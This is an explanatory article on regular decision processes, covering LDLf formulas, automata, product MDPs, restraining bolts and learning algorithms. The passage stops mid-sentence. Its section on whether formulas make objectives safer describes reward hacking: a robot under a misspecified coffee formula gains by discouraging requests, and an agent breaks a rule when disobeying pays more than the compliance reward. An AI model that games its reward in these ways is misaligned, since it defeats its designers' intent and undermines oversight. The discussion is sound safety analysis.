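# Regular decision processes: Brafman and De Giacomo's model for tasks that depend on history

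## What is a regular decision process, and what can it describe?

A regular decision process (RDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose responses may depend on anything that has happened so far. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward. The one condition is that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, must be able to track how the responses depend on the past. Ronen Brafman of Ben-Gurion University and Giuseppe De Giacomo, then at Sapienza University of Rome, introduced the model in 2019 at IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. Researchers use it in planning, where the agent knows how the environment works, and in reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn from experience how to act well.

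### The Markov assumption

A regular decision process (RDP) extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward *i* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^i, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

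In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. For example, if a robot on a grid succeeds in moving north from a given cell with probability 0.9, that probability is the same whatever route the robot took to the cell. This Markov assumption makes MDPs easy to solve, because a policy can depend on the current state alone.

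Many ordinary situations break the assumption. In *Regular Decision Processes*, Brafman and De Giacomo give several examples: a person is more likely to get into a restricted area after obtaining permission, a car is more likely to skid if it rained and then froze, and a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if its owner asked for some. The coffee example has a non-Markovian reward, a type that other researchers had studied since the 1990s. In the other two, how the world itself behaves depends on the past.

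Designers usually handle dependence on history by adding memory to the state, such as a variable for "permission granted", which makes the process Markovian again. Brafman and De Giacomo have two objections. First, a robot's state representation may be built in, tied to its sensors and chosen by someone who did not know the environment in which the robot would have to learn. Second, even a designer who can choose the state freely may find it much simpler to describe how the process depends on the past than to work out the right memory variables, since the equivalent Markov model can be exponentially larger.

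### Automata, regular expressions and LDLf

To specify how a task depends on the past, we need a language for describing histories. A history, or trace, is the finite sequence of states and actions so far. A finite automaton reads such a sequence one symbol at a time, starting from a fixed state of its own and changing state by fixed rules. Some of its own states are accepting, and it accepts a sequence if it finishes in one of them. For example, an automaton with two states can recognize the histories in which it has rained at some point. It starts in "dry", moves to the accepting state "wet" on the first rainy day, and stays there.

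A regular language is a set of sequences that some finite automaton recognises. Regular expressions are patterns that describe exactly these sets. In the notation used here, a semicolon means "followed by", a plus sign means "or", and a star means "any number of times, including none". Since `true` matches any day, the pattern `true*; Rain; true*` matches any sequence of days that includes a rainy day.

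Regular expressions are awkward to negate because doing so requires converting the pattern to a deterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger, swapping the accepting and rejecting states, and translating back. De Giacomo and Vardi's 2013 paper *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* proposed LDLf, a logic with the full power of regular expressions plus "not" and "and". Its main construct, `⟨ρ⟩φ`, is true at a step if some stretch of the trace starting there matches the regular expression ρ and the formula φ holds where the stretch stops. `[ρ]φ` requires φ to hold after every matching stretch. For example, `⟨true*; Rain; true*⟩end`, where `end` denotes the end of the trace, is true of exactly the histories that contain rain.

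The older logic LTLf, which builds its formulas from "next" and "until", can express less than LDLf. For instance, no LTLf formula picks out the sequences of even length, which the regular expression `(true; true)*` does. Smith and Vardi (2025) note in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that the added power does not raise the worst-case complexity of checking whether a formula can be true. Ronca and De Giacomo (2021) give an example in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* where a modeller would need this power. An agent crosses a grid two cells high, with one enemy in each column, and every time the agent runs into an enemy, the two sets of probabilities that govern the enemies' positions swap. To predict the next enemy's position, the agent must know whether it has had an odd or an even number of collisions. A single bit tracks this, and LDLf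 can express it but LTLf cannot.

### The 2019 definition

Brafman and De Giacomo start from the most general case, the non-Markovian decision process (NMDP), an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards depend on the entire history s₀, …, s_k instead of the last state. This model is too general to work with because a function over infinitely many histories may have no finite description. In general, nobody can specify or learn such a function, and it is not obvious in advance that an optimal policy exists. An RDP is an NMDP whose transitions and rewards have a finite description in LDLf.

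The states in this definition are truth assignments to a list of propositions such as "at A" or "damaged". Each action also leaves a proposition in the state that follows it, so formulas can refer to past actions. The transition function is a finite set of quadruples (φ, a, P′, π):

- φ is an LDLf formula about the history;
- a is an action;
- P′ is the set of propositions that the action affects when φ holds;
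- π is a joint probability distribution over the new values of those propositions.

Propositions outside P′ keep their old values. The formulas attached to any one action must be mutually exclusive, so that at most one distribution applies after any history. They need not cover every history, and the action is unavailable after a history that satisfies none of them.

Rewards are specified more simply, by a finite set of pairs (φ, r), where φ is a formula and r is a number. The agent receives the sum of r over all pairs whose formula is true of the history, and here the formulas may overlap. For example, the pair with formula `⟨true*; RqstAnn; (¬DlvdAnn)*; DlvdAnn⟩end` and number 10 rewards the robot for bringing Ann coffee after she has asked for it. The robot gets nothing for a second cup without a new request, because the pattern allows no other delivery between the request and the last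 step.

The paper's main example of history-dependent transitions is a drive from A to B in winter. It uses two formulas, here labelled *wet* and *icy*:

- *wet*: `⟨true*; Rain; (¬(Tmp>5))*⟩end`, meaning that it rained and the temperature has not gone above 5°C since;
- *icy*: `⟨true*; Rain; Tmp<0; (¬(Tmp>2))*⟩end`, meaning that it rained, the temperature at the next step was below zero, and it has not gone above 2°C since.

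If the car is at A and undamaged and the history is icy, driving brings it to B undamaged with probability 0.8 and to B damaged with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it is damaged and never reaches B. If the history is wet but not icy, these probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Every icy history is also wet, so a logic with negation is useful here because the condition "but not icy" keeps the two quadruples from overlapping.

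Suppose the car waits at A through the following five days, with no rain before them.

| Day | Weather | Formula that holds | Chance of reaching B undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain, 4°C | wet only | 0.98 |
| 2 | dry, −3°C | icy | 0.8 |
| 3 | dry, 1°C | icy | 0.8 |
| 4 | dry, 3°C | wet only | 0.98 |
| 5 | dry, 8°C | neither | no quadruple applies |

Day 3 is dry and above freezing, yet the road is as dangerous as on day 2. A model that used only the current day's weather would not capture this. On day 5 the car cannot drive at all, but only because the example has two lines. A complete model would have another quadruple for ordinary roads. Tracking the icy formula takes an automaton with three states, "clear", "just rained" and "icy". It enters "icy" when frost directly follows rain and leaves it when the temperature rises above 2°C.

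### The same model without formulas

Most later work defines the model with automata instead of logic. Ronca and De Giacomo define an RDP as an NMDP whose transition and reward functions can be computed by finite transducers. A finite transducer is an automaton that produces an output in each state instead of accepting or rejecting. Here the output is a table that gives the probabilities of what comes next for each action.

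Murjani and Patel (2026) give a compact definition with four parts, (Q, q₀, δ, e), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*. Q is a finite set of automaton states and q₀ is the initial one. The function δ gives the next automaton state from the current one, the action and the observation. The function e gives a probability distribution over observations for each automaton state and action, and the reward is part of the observation. The agent never sees the automaton state, but the history determines it.

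Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022), in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the LDLf definition reduces to this one because every LDLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton. The transducer runs one automaton for each formula in the quadruples and reward pairs, all on the same history, and also stores the last observed state. These machines have finitely many joint states, and the current joint state determines which formulas hold. The transducer then outputs the distribution and reward that go with those formulas. A transducer can also be translated back into LDLf. The histories that lead it to a particular state form a regular language, so some LDLf formula describes them, and one quadruple for each pair of transducer state and action reproduces the process. The formulas are mutually exclusive because each history leads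 to only one state.

The 2019 paper defined the model through LDLf formulas. Its full-length version, *Regular decision processes* (Brafman and De Giacomo, 2024), which appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024, adopts the broader view and characterises the model by a dependence on the past that is regular in the sense of language theory. The quadruples and pairs become a special form, the "factored RDP", and a modeller may write the formulas in any of several temporal logics on finite traces or as regular expressions. The class of processes stays the same.

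### Longer memory than a fixed window

An older model of history dependence is the k-order MDP, in which the next state depends on the last k states. Its equivalent MDP grows exponentially with k, and no k is large enough to model the icy road. For any k, two histories can both end in k dry days at 1°C but differ before that. In one, rain is followed by a dry day at −3°C, and in the other, by a dry day at 1°C. The last k states are identical, but the chance of a safe drive is 0.8 after the first history and 0.98 after the second.

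Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, use a maze with the same property. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, and its first observation indicates whether the goal lies above or below the junction at the other end. After that, every cell of the corridor looks the same, and the agent can stay there for any length of time, so no fixed-length window of recent observations is guaranteed to include the first one. An RDP represents the maze with two copies of its 13-cell map, one for each goal position, and the first observation determines which copy applies. As Deb and colleagues note, an RDP has the Markov property over its automaton states but not over the observations.

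### What a finite automaton cannot count

The automaton can store a fact forever, but it can store only finitely many different facts. Brafman and De Giacomo give the example of a robot that should earn a reward if the number of cups served exactly equals the number of requests. No RDP can express this, because the automaton would need a separate state for every possible number of outstanding requests, and that number has no limit. The coffee formula above shows the effect on a small scale. If Ann asks twice and then receives two cups, the robot collects 10 only once, because the formula does not record that a second request is outstanding.

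Capping the number of open requests removes the difficulty. If at most three can be open at a time, five states are enough, one for each number of cups owed from zero to three and one for anything out of range. For real equipment with a finite queue, the limit may never matter. But the number of states grows with the cap, and with several separate counters, their state counts multiply.

### RDPs and partial observability

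In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the world has a hidden Markov state, and the agent sees only observations that depend on this state and may be noisy. The agent can maintain a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state, and update it after every step. In general, there are infinitely many possible belief states, and finding an optimal infinite-horizon policy is undecidable. By contrast, any RDP can be converted into a finite MDP.

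Brafman and De Giacomo show that a POMDP has an equivalent RDP if every hidden variable is a regular function of what the agent has observed, and that every RDP has an equivalent POMDP of this kind. In an extended abstract from the same year, also titled *Regular Decision Processes*, they explain that each hidden variable in such a POMDP essentially holds the state of one of the automata. An agent that knows the model and has a full record of its observations therefore always knows the hidden state. Ronca and colleagues find a somewhat more general case that is still finite, in which the agent may be uncertain about the hidden state of the POMDP but can reach only finitely many belief states.

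Brafman and De Giacomo thought it "most likely" that RDPs cover strictly less than POMDPs. An example with a hidden coin confirms this. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, each equally likely at the start, and the agent earns 1 whenever it predicts a flip correctly. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 coin by 1.5 and every tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds after any history are 1.5 to the power of heads minus tails. Each value of that difference gives a different probability that the next flip is heads, so there are infinitely many such probabilities. A finite transducer has only finitely many outputs, so no RDP reproduces the process exactly. As in the coffee cup example, the obstacle is an unbounded difference between two counts.

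The two kinds of model differ in expressive power because of their probabilities. Brafman and De Giacomo report that they are equally expressive when each action has a set of possible outcomes with no probabilities attached. A belief is then only a set of hidden states, so a finite number of hidden states allows only finitely many beliefs.

Predictive state representations (PSRs) share with RDPs the aim of modelling a system without hidden states. A PSR describes the present by the probabilities of certain tests, where a test is a sequence of actions and observations and its probability is the chance of seeing those observations if one performs those actions. In a linear PSR, a fixed list of core tests is enough to calculate the probability of every other test, and the list need be no longer than the number of hidden states in an equivalent POMDP. Brafman and De Giacomo arrange the models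 by expressive power as follows:

MDP < k-order MDP < RDP ≤ POMDP < PSR

With the observed state fixed, RDPs describe processes that no MDP can. If the modeller may add states, a finite MDP can match any RDP, though the RDP is shorter and easier to read. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) treats RDPs and finite MDPs as equally expressive, and it differs from the account above only in what the modeller may change. The 2019 paper's objections to memory variables are therefore that they take work to add, that they make the MDP larger, and that using them assumes someone can build that MDP.

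### How much is the approximation theorem worth?

Some POMDPs have no exactly equivalent RDP. But according to the paper, for every infinite-horizon POMDP with discounted rewards and every error ε > 0, there is an RDP over the observable propositions alone whose optimal policy is within ε of optimal in the POMDP. Taken at face value, this would let an RDP replace any such POMDP.

The proof cuts the problem off at some horizon H, because discounting makes rewards far in the future hardly count. There are finitely many histories up to H, so we can treat each one as a state. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) sets out this standard construction, the history-based MDP, in which the next state is the old history with the new action and observation added. Brafman and De Giacomo turn it into an automaton whose states are the histories, group the histories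 that lead to the same distribution, and write one formula for each group. The formulas always exist because any finite set of histories is regular.

The size of the automaton depends on H, the number of steps it must track. With rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards after step H are worth at most γ^H/(1 − γ) in total. For a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, we need 10 × 0.9^H ≤ 0.1, so H = 44. With two actions and two observations, each step has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^44 histories of that length, or about 3 × 10^26. A discount factor of 0.99 raises H to 688 and the number of histories to roughly 10^414. Grouping the histories reduces the number of formulas, but each formula's automaton still has a state for every history.

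So the theorem establishes that an approximating RDP exists, but the machine it constructs is too large to store. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) notes more generally that every stochastic process is Markovian if its state is its complete past, but that this choice of state compresses nothing. The theorem also uses the past as the state, with a cut-off to keep it finite.

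Much smaller machines can exist. The coin game has two actions, two observations and rewards of 0 or 1, so the proof's construction would involve about 3 × 10^26 histories at the settings above. But because the order of the flips doesn't matter, an automaton with 89 states, one for each possible lead of heads over tails from −44 to 44, reproduces the game exactly for 44 steps. Finding that automaton required knowing how the coin works, and the theorem provides no method for finding such a machine and no useful bound on its size in other cases. Brafman and De Giacomo named both as challenges for future work. The 2019 abstract presented the approximation of POMDPs as an advantage, but the abstract of the 2024 article doesn't mention it.

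## How does a written objective become a policy?

Software can translate the formula into an automaton, add the automaton's state to what the agent observes, and solve the result as an ordinary MDP. The coffee reward is small enough to follow through these steps.

### From the formula to an automaton

In Brafman and De Giacomo's coffee example, the robot earns 10 when it brings Ann coffee that she has asked for, with no other delivery to her in between. The formula for this condition is `⟨true*; RqstAnn; (¬DlvdAnn)*; DlvdAnn⟩end`. The process checks it against the history so far after every step, so the robot receives the reward as soon as it delivers the coffee.

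An automaton with three states can do the checking:

- "Idle" is the starting state. A request leads to "owed", and anything else leaves the automaton where it is.
- In "owed", a delivery leads to "served". Anything else changes nothing.
- "Served" is the accepting state. A request leads from it to "owed", and any other step leads back to "idle".

The robot earns 10 whenever the automaton enters "served". All three histories below end with a delivery, but only one of these deliveries earns anything.

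| Steps | Automaton state after each step | Reward at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| request, nothing, deliver | owed, owed, served | 10 |
| nothing, nothing, deliver | idle, idle, idle | 0 |
| request, deliver, deliver | owed, served, idle | 0 |

In the last history, the robot has already earned its 10 at the second step.

Three states are enough only if a request and a delivery never happen in the same step. If Ann can order another cup just as one arrives, the automaton needs a fourth state, which is accepting and also records the new request. Someone drawing the automaton by hand could easily miss this case. Brafman and De Giacomo point to existing programs that translate formulas into automata, which they expect to save modellers effort and prevent errors.

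### The product MDP

A state of the product MDP consists of the observed state and the current state of each formula's automaton. When the agent acts, the observed state changes according to the RDP's probabilities. Each automaton then reads the new observed state and changes its own state by a fixed rule. The accepting automata determine which rewards the agent receives and which probabilities apply to its next action.

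The product generates the same histories as the RDP, with the same probabilities and rewards. Brafman and De Giacomo's extended abstract states that a given sequence of actions yields identical distributions over sequences of states in both processes. The proof is by induction on the length of the history. Both processes start in the same observed state. Any history fixes the state of every automaton, so it corresponds to exactly one product state. That state determines which formulas hold, so both processes give the same reward and the same probabilities for the next step. To use a product policy in the original process, the agent runs the automata alongside its history and takes the action that the policy assigns to the resulting product state. The policy has the same expected reward in both processes, so an optimal policy for one gives an optimal policy for the other.

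A small example shows how much the added state can improve a policy. Suppose Ann's door is open half the time, at random from step to step, and the robot can deliver only when it is open. Each cup delivered subtracts 2 from the robot's reward. Ann makes a request with probability 0.2 in any step in which the robot waits, and the discount factor is 0.9. Six product states matter here, because the door can be open or closed in each of the three automaton states. The best policy is to deliver when coffee is owed and the door is open, and otherwise to wait. Its expected discounted reward from the start is about 9.9. A robot that sees only the current step can't remember earlier requests. Its best fixed rule is to deliver only if Ann asks while the door is open, which gives about 6.6.

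### An optimal policy exists, at a price

Every RDP has an optimal policy, which was not obvious for non-Markovian processes in general. This follows because the product is a finite MDP, and every finite MDP with discounted rewards has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Brafman and De Giacomo also show that some optimal policy is regular, meaning that it consists of a finite list of formulas with one action each, and exactly one formula holds after any history in which the agent can still act. The policy can therefore be written in the same language as the objective. In the example, the robot delivers if the history satisfies `⟨true*; RqstAnn; (¬DlvdAnn)*⟩end` and the door is open, and waits otherwise.

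An algorithm can find an optimal policy in doubly exponential time (the complexity class 2EXPTIME), which means that the running time may grow like 2 to the power of 2^n for a description of length n. Brafman and De Giacomo also prove that finding a policy with at least a given value is 2EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case. They derive this from a known result about planning for temporal goals when actions have several possible outcomes, using a reward to represent the goal.

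Translating the formulas can produce very large automata. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, split the translation into two stages. The first turns the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can follow several paths at once and may be exponentially larger than the formula. The second makes the automaton deterministic by tracking the set of states those paths could have reached, and N states have 2^N subsets. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs 21 states to check whether it rained on the first of the last 20 days, but a deterministic one needs 2^20, or about a million, because it must remember the weather on each of those days. Once the automata are built, solving their product with the MDP takes time polynomial in the product's number of states.

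Brafman and De Giacomo reply that the translation often yields compact automata in practice, citing experiments by Tabakov and Vardi from 2005. They add that limiting the length of formulas would remove one of the exponentials, and that short formulas could still refer to the distant past, as the coffee formula does. The 2019 paper reports no measurements, but Hahn and colleagues tested a related translation on 10,000 random formulas with four propositions each. It finished within ten minutes for 99.47% of them. The automata averaged about 48,000 states before simplification and about 7 after it, and the largest intermediate result had 25 million states. This supports the claim that the final automata are usually small, although random formulas may not resemble those that designers write, and a program may need a lot of memory to compute even a small automaton.

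Combining several objectives increases the number of states further. Brafman and colleagues show that if each formula's automaton is as small as possible, no two states of the combined automaton can be merged, because the program must track each reward separately. A designer can add an objective without rebuilding the rest, but ten objectives with three automaton states each can produce as many as 59,049 combinations. If the program builds the combined automaton forward from the initial state, it creates only the combinations that can occur.

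### Rewards, reward machines and restraining bolts

The product construction is older than RDPs. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove introduced decision processes with non-Markovian rewards in 1996 and specified the rewards in a temporal logic of the past, with formulas such as "a request came earlier, and now there is coffee". Brafman and colleagues replaced that logic with LDLf, which is strictly more expressive. In both cases, the transitions are Markovian and only the reward requires automata. RDPs apply the same construction to the transitions as well.

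With a reward machine, the designer skips the formula and directly specifies a finite-state machine that reads labels of the environment's states and produces a reward on each transition. Hahn and colleagues define its product with an MDP in much the same way as above. The coffee task needs only two states, "idle" and "owed", because the reward of 10 can be given on the transition for a delivery while coffee is owed. This version also handles a request and a delivery in the same step. The designer gains direct control over when rewards arrive, but has to build the machine correctly without a program that translates a formula into one.

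*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) separates a learning agent from the outside authority that sets its rules. The agent has its own sensors and rewards, and the authority writes LTLf or LDLf formulas about things the agent may be unable to sense. The restraining bolt, named after the devices that restrict droids in *Star Wars*, has separate sensors and runs the automata for these formulas. It sends the agent only the current automaton states and an extra reward when a formula holds. In one example, a robot at a party can locate the snacks, drinks and people but cannot tell one person from another. The bolt can sense identity, age and what each guest has received, and it rewards the robot for serving everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors.

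| Approach | Who writes the objective | Who senses its propositions | Can the dynamics depend on history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Markovian reward | the modeller, as formulas with rewards | the agent | no |
| Reward machine | the designer, as a machine | a labelling of the environment's states | no |
| Restraining bolt | an outside authority, as formulas with rewards | the bolt's own sensors | no, given the agent's and the bolt's features together |
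| RDP | the modeller, as formulas for rewards and transitions | the agent | yes, if a finite automaton can track the dependence |

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy over its own state and the automaton states, without a model of how its features relate to the bolt's. The proof assumes that the bolt's next reading depends only on the agent's state, the automaton states and the action, which can be false. Suppose a bar opens every other minute, only the bolt can sense whether it is open, and the formula rewards serving one drink. Until the robot succeeds, the automaton stays in the same state whether the bar is open or closed. If failed attempts are penalized, a robot that counts minutes will do better than any policy based only on its own state and the automaton's. The result therefore does not hold in general without the assumption about the bolt's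 readings.

In simulation, the party robot learned to serve two guests correctly after about a minute of training. With the same bolt, two agents with different abilities learned to clear the bricks in the video game Breakout from left to right. But De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limit for each problem so that training would always find a policy consistent with the formulas. The experiments therefore show that the method can work, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail if the training time were fixed in advance.

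### Objectives without an end

All of these formulas describe finite histories, but no finite history can establish that the robot has complied with an instruction to keep visiting two laboratories forever. Hahn and colleagues introduced omega-regular decision processes, which extend RDPs to such behaviour. When the agent acts, it may also make a promise about its entire future, and the reward can depend on that promise. If the agent breaks a promise, it receives the worst possible payoff, regardless of the rewards it has collected.

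In their example, a robot earns rewards for trips between a clean and a dirty laboratory. A shorter route leads past a device that may permanently disable the robot. If that risk is small enough, a robot that only maximises expected discounted reward will take the shorter route. A robot required to visit both laboratories infinitely often must take the longer one.

With promises in linear temporal logic, finding a nearly optimal policy is again 2EXPTIME-complete, but an optimal policy may no longer exist. Suppose an agent earns 1 for choosing *a* and 0 for choosing *b*, and has promised to choose *b* infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing *a* fifty times and then *b* forever earns a total discounted reward of about 9.95. Delaying the first *b* always increases this total, but no policy that keeps the promise reaches 10. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*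 (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses newer logics that can express everything linear temporal logic can about infinite traces, while still allowing efficient methods based on finite automata.

### Do formulas make objectives safer?

The 2019 paper on RDPs makes no claim about AI safety. But De Giacomo and colleagues place restraining bolts within research on safety guarantees for learning systems, and Hahn and colleagues motivate their model partly by reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designer did not intend. A formula helps here because people can read it and run its automaton on test histories, as in the table of coffee deliveries, before any agent trains on it. But it helps only if it captures the right aim, which is easy to get wrong.

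Brafman and colleagues offer another coffee formula, `[true*](request → ⟨true*⟩coffee)`, which means that every request eventually leads to coffee. Although this sounds like the original objective, the formula is also true of any history without a request, so a robot that receives a reward of 10 whenever it holds will receive 10 at every step before the first request. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent silence gives a total reward of 100. This robot does best if Ann never asks, whereas the robot with the original formula gains reward from each new request. If they can influence how often Ann asks, this robot has a reason to discourage requests and the other to encourage them. Brafman and colleagues also describe giving the reward only once, at the end of a complete history, which would greatly reduce the reward for silence but not remove it.

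Even a well-chosen formula depends on accurate sensors. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that the party bolt could use a commercial face-recognition service to identify guests. If the service mistakes a sixteen-year-old for an adult, the automaton records a permitted drink and the robot receives its reward. Checking the formula would not reveal the error, which is in the propositions it receives.

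A reward for compliance also leaves the agent free to break the rule when doing so earns more reward. If obeying adds 10 and the agent's own task offers 12 more for disobeying, the optimal policy is to disobey. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore say that setting the bolt's rewards requires knowing the rough size of the agent's own rewards. They state that they do not guarantee compliance during or after training, partly because an authority may ask for something the agent cannot do. Verifying a finished policy would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's features, which the method avoids using during learning.

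A stricter alternative is to remove forbidden actions altogether. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, a 2023 workshop paper by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, including De Giacomo, notes that the original bolts give no safety guarantees because they change only the reward. Its version gives each action a formula about the past, and the agent may take the action only when that formula holds. In the party task, the agent also learned faster this way. A fuller account by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, *Pure-Past Action Masking*, proves that the agent can still learn the best policy among those that obey the formulas, provided that at least one action is always available. Because these formulas use only "yesterday" and "since", the method can track them by storing the truth value of each subformula, so the number of added state features grows only linearly with the length of the formulas.

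This guarantees that the agent obeys the formulas as written. In one of their examples, a 100-litre water tank has a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, and the formula allows the agent to open it only when the tank holds 93 litres or less. With an inflow of at most 2 litres per second, the tank holds at most 99 litres after three seconds. If the inflow were 3 litres per second, the agent could obey the formula and still overflow the tank. Whoever chose the 93-litre limit had to know how the tank behaves, and the guarantee prevents overflow only if that knowledge is correct.

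### Learning the objective from rewards

Sometimes the agent isn't given the formula and must learn from experience what earns a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2020) study this problem for worlds with Markovian dynamics. They observe that an agent treating the coffee reward as Markovian may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much a cup costs.

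Their agent stores its histories, marks which of them led to a reward, and passes them to a program that learns automata. It then adds the learned automaton's state to its own and continues with ordinary reinforcement learning, revising the automaton as new evidence arrives. One version uses state merging, which starts from a tree of all recorded histories and combines states that seem equivalent. A wrong merge early in the process can badly distort the result. The other version uses L*, an algorithm that learns by asking a teacher whether particular sequences belong to the language and whether its current guess is correct. The agent must act as the teacher. It answers a question about a sequence by trying to make that sequence happen, and it tests a guess by looking for a history that the guess classifies wrongly.

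Gaon and Brafman prove that the L* version converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if the rewards are regular functions of the history and the underlying learning algorithm converges and keeps exploring. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. If a question concerns 20 steps whose outcomes each have probability one half, the agent will reproduce the sequence about once in a million attempts. In the implementation, the agent gives up after a fixed number of attempts and marks the sequence as unrewarded. This lets the program continue, but it can mean that the automaton is built from false answers.

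When the dynamics are Markovian, the probability that Ann's door will be open is the same whether or not coffee is owed, so the agent can pool observations from all automaton states and estimate each transition probability once. If it knows the automaton, it can also reuse each observed step for every automaton state by working out what the next automaton state and reward would have been. Its estimates of how the world behaves remain valid when it revises the automaton.

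Pooling data across histories fails when the dynamics depend on history too. In the winter driving example, the chance of a safe drive on a dry day at 1°C is either 0.8 or 0.98, depending on the earlier weather. An agent that pools equal numbers of drives of each kind will estimate about 0.89, which is wrong for both, and more data in the same mix will not correct it. The agent needs a separate estimate for each of the two automaton states, but it cannot separate its data until it has found the automaton. Rewards alone may not be enough to find it, because two histories can produce the same reward now and still lead to different futures.

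## Can an agent learn such a process by acting in it?

An agent that doesn't know the automaton has to discover which differences between histories matter, using only the observations and rewards that follow its actions. Brafman and De Giacomo's 2019 paper sketched a method in which the agent groups histories that lead to similar outcomes, learns an automaton that recognises each group, and converts each automaton into a formula. Later researchers turned the sketch into working algorithms, and the hardest part was deciding which histories to group together.

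### Clustering histories

*Learning and Solving Regular Decision Processes* (Abadi and Brafman, 2020) presented the first such algorithm. It learns one Mealy machine, a finite automaton that produces an output on every transition, instead of a separate automaton for each group of histories. Each output labels a group of histories, and each label stands for a probability distribution over the next observation, together with an expected reward. For example, suppose a slot machine has two arms that pay out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and the two probabilities swap whenever the agent wins. A Mealy machine with two states can describe this, because it only has to track whether the number of wins is odd or even.

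The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The agent collects histories, either by favouring the actions it has tried least or by ordinary reinforcement learning with some exploration.
2. For each history and next action, it records how often each observation followed.
3. It merges histories with similar records into clusters. Histories with too few samples join the nearest cluster at the end.
4. A program for learning automata finds a Mealy machine that outputs the right cluster label for each history.
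5. The agent adds the machine's state to what it observes and starts again.

The agent chooses actions with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations in the learned model and tries the actions that look promising more often. The search needs only the current observation and machine state, so the agent never has to build the whole product MDP. Abadi and Brafman report near-optimal policies in their test domains but do not prove a guarantee.

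Ronca and De Giacomo object to the second step because an agent may see each long history only once. Their example is the enemy corridor described earlier, where the agent earns 1 for every enemy it avoids and each collision swaps the enemies' probabilities. Suppose each enemy is in the upper cell with probability 0.6 before a swap and 0.4 after it. In a corridor of 50 columns, the chance that any two of a million crossings produce the same history is below 1%. The agent therefore sees only one outcome after each long history, either a collision or a clear cell. Joining rare histories to the nearest cluster doesn't help, because a history followed by a collision goes to the cluster where collisions are most common, even if it doesn't belong there. The number of episodes the method needs can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the corridor.

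### Merging states whose futures look alike

Ronca and De Giacomo's 2021 algorithm avoids this problem by pooling histories while it builds the automaton. The agent first explores at random. After each step, it ends the episode with a fixed probability *p* and otherwise picks any action with equal probability. If it knows that the automaton has at most *n̂* states, it sets *p* to 1/(10*n̂* + 1). An episode then averages 10*n̂* actions and has at least a 90% chance of lasting *n̂* steps, which is long enough to reveal the differences between states.

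An RDP explored in this way behaves like a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), a machine that generates sequences of symbols. Each state has fixed probabilities for the next symbol, and that symbol determines the next state. Here each symbol combines an action, an observation and a reward. Researchers have studied how to learn PDFAs since the 1990s, so the agent can use an existing algorithm.

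That algorithm builds the automaton outwards from its initial state. Each symbol that can follow a known state leads to a candidate state, and the algorithm compares the continuations recorded from the candidate with those from each known state. If the continuations look alike, it merges the candidate with the known state and pools their data. A candidate that differs from every known state becomes a known state, and the symbols that can follow it lead to new candidates. In the corridor, a history with no collisions and a history with two collisions merge if they end in the same column, because the probabilities of what comes next are the same. All the histories that reach column 40 with an even number of collisions therefore lead to one state, which a random agent visits on about half of its crossings.

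The agent then turns the learned automaton into an MDP by dividing out the probability of choosing each action during exploration. It solves the MDP by value iteration, which starts with a value of zero for every action in every state and repeatedly recalculates each value from the expected reward and the values of the next states.

### What the guarantee depends on

Ronca and De Giacomo prove that this method has a PAC guarantee, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent reaches a policy within ε of the best, and the number of steps is polynomial in 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and seven quantities that describe the process. Four of these are the number of actions, the largest reward, 1/(1 − γ) and the number of automaton states. The other three are the inverses of the following:

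- Reachability, ρ, is the probability that random actions lead to a given automaton state within as many steps as the automaton has states, taken for the state that is hardest to reach.
- Distinguishability, μ, measures how different the futures of two automaton states are. For each pair of states, find the continuation whose probability under random actions differs most between them. The distinguishability of the process is that difference for the pair where it is smallest.
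- The degree of determinism, η, is the smallest non-zero probability of any observation. It is 1 if the process is deterministic.

In the corridor, reachability is one half, because a random choice between two cells hits the enemy half the time, wherever the enemy tends to stand. The hardest states to tell apart are the two in the same column. The chance of choosing the upper cell and meeting the enemy there differs between these states by 0.2 if the enemy's two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, but by only 0.02 if they are 0.52 and 0.48.

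When the agent knows a limit *n̂* on the number of states, the amount of data it needs grows at most in proportion to

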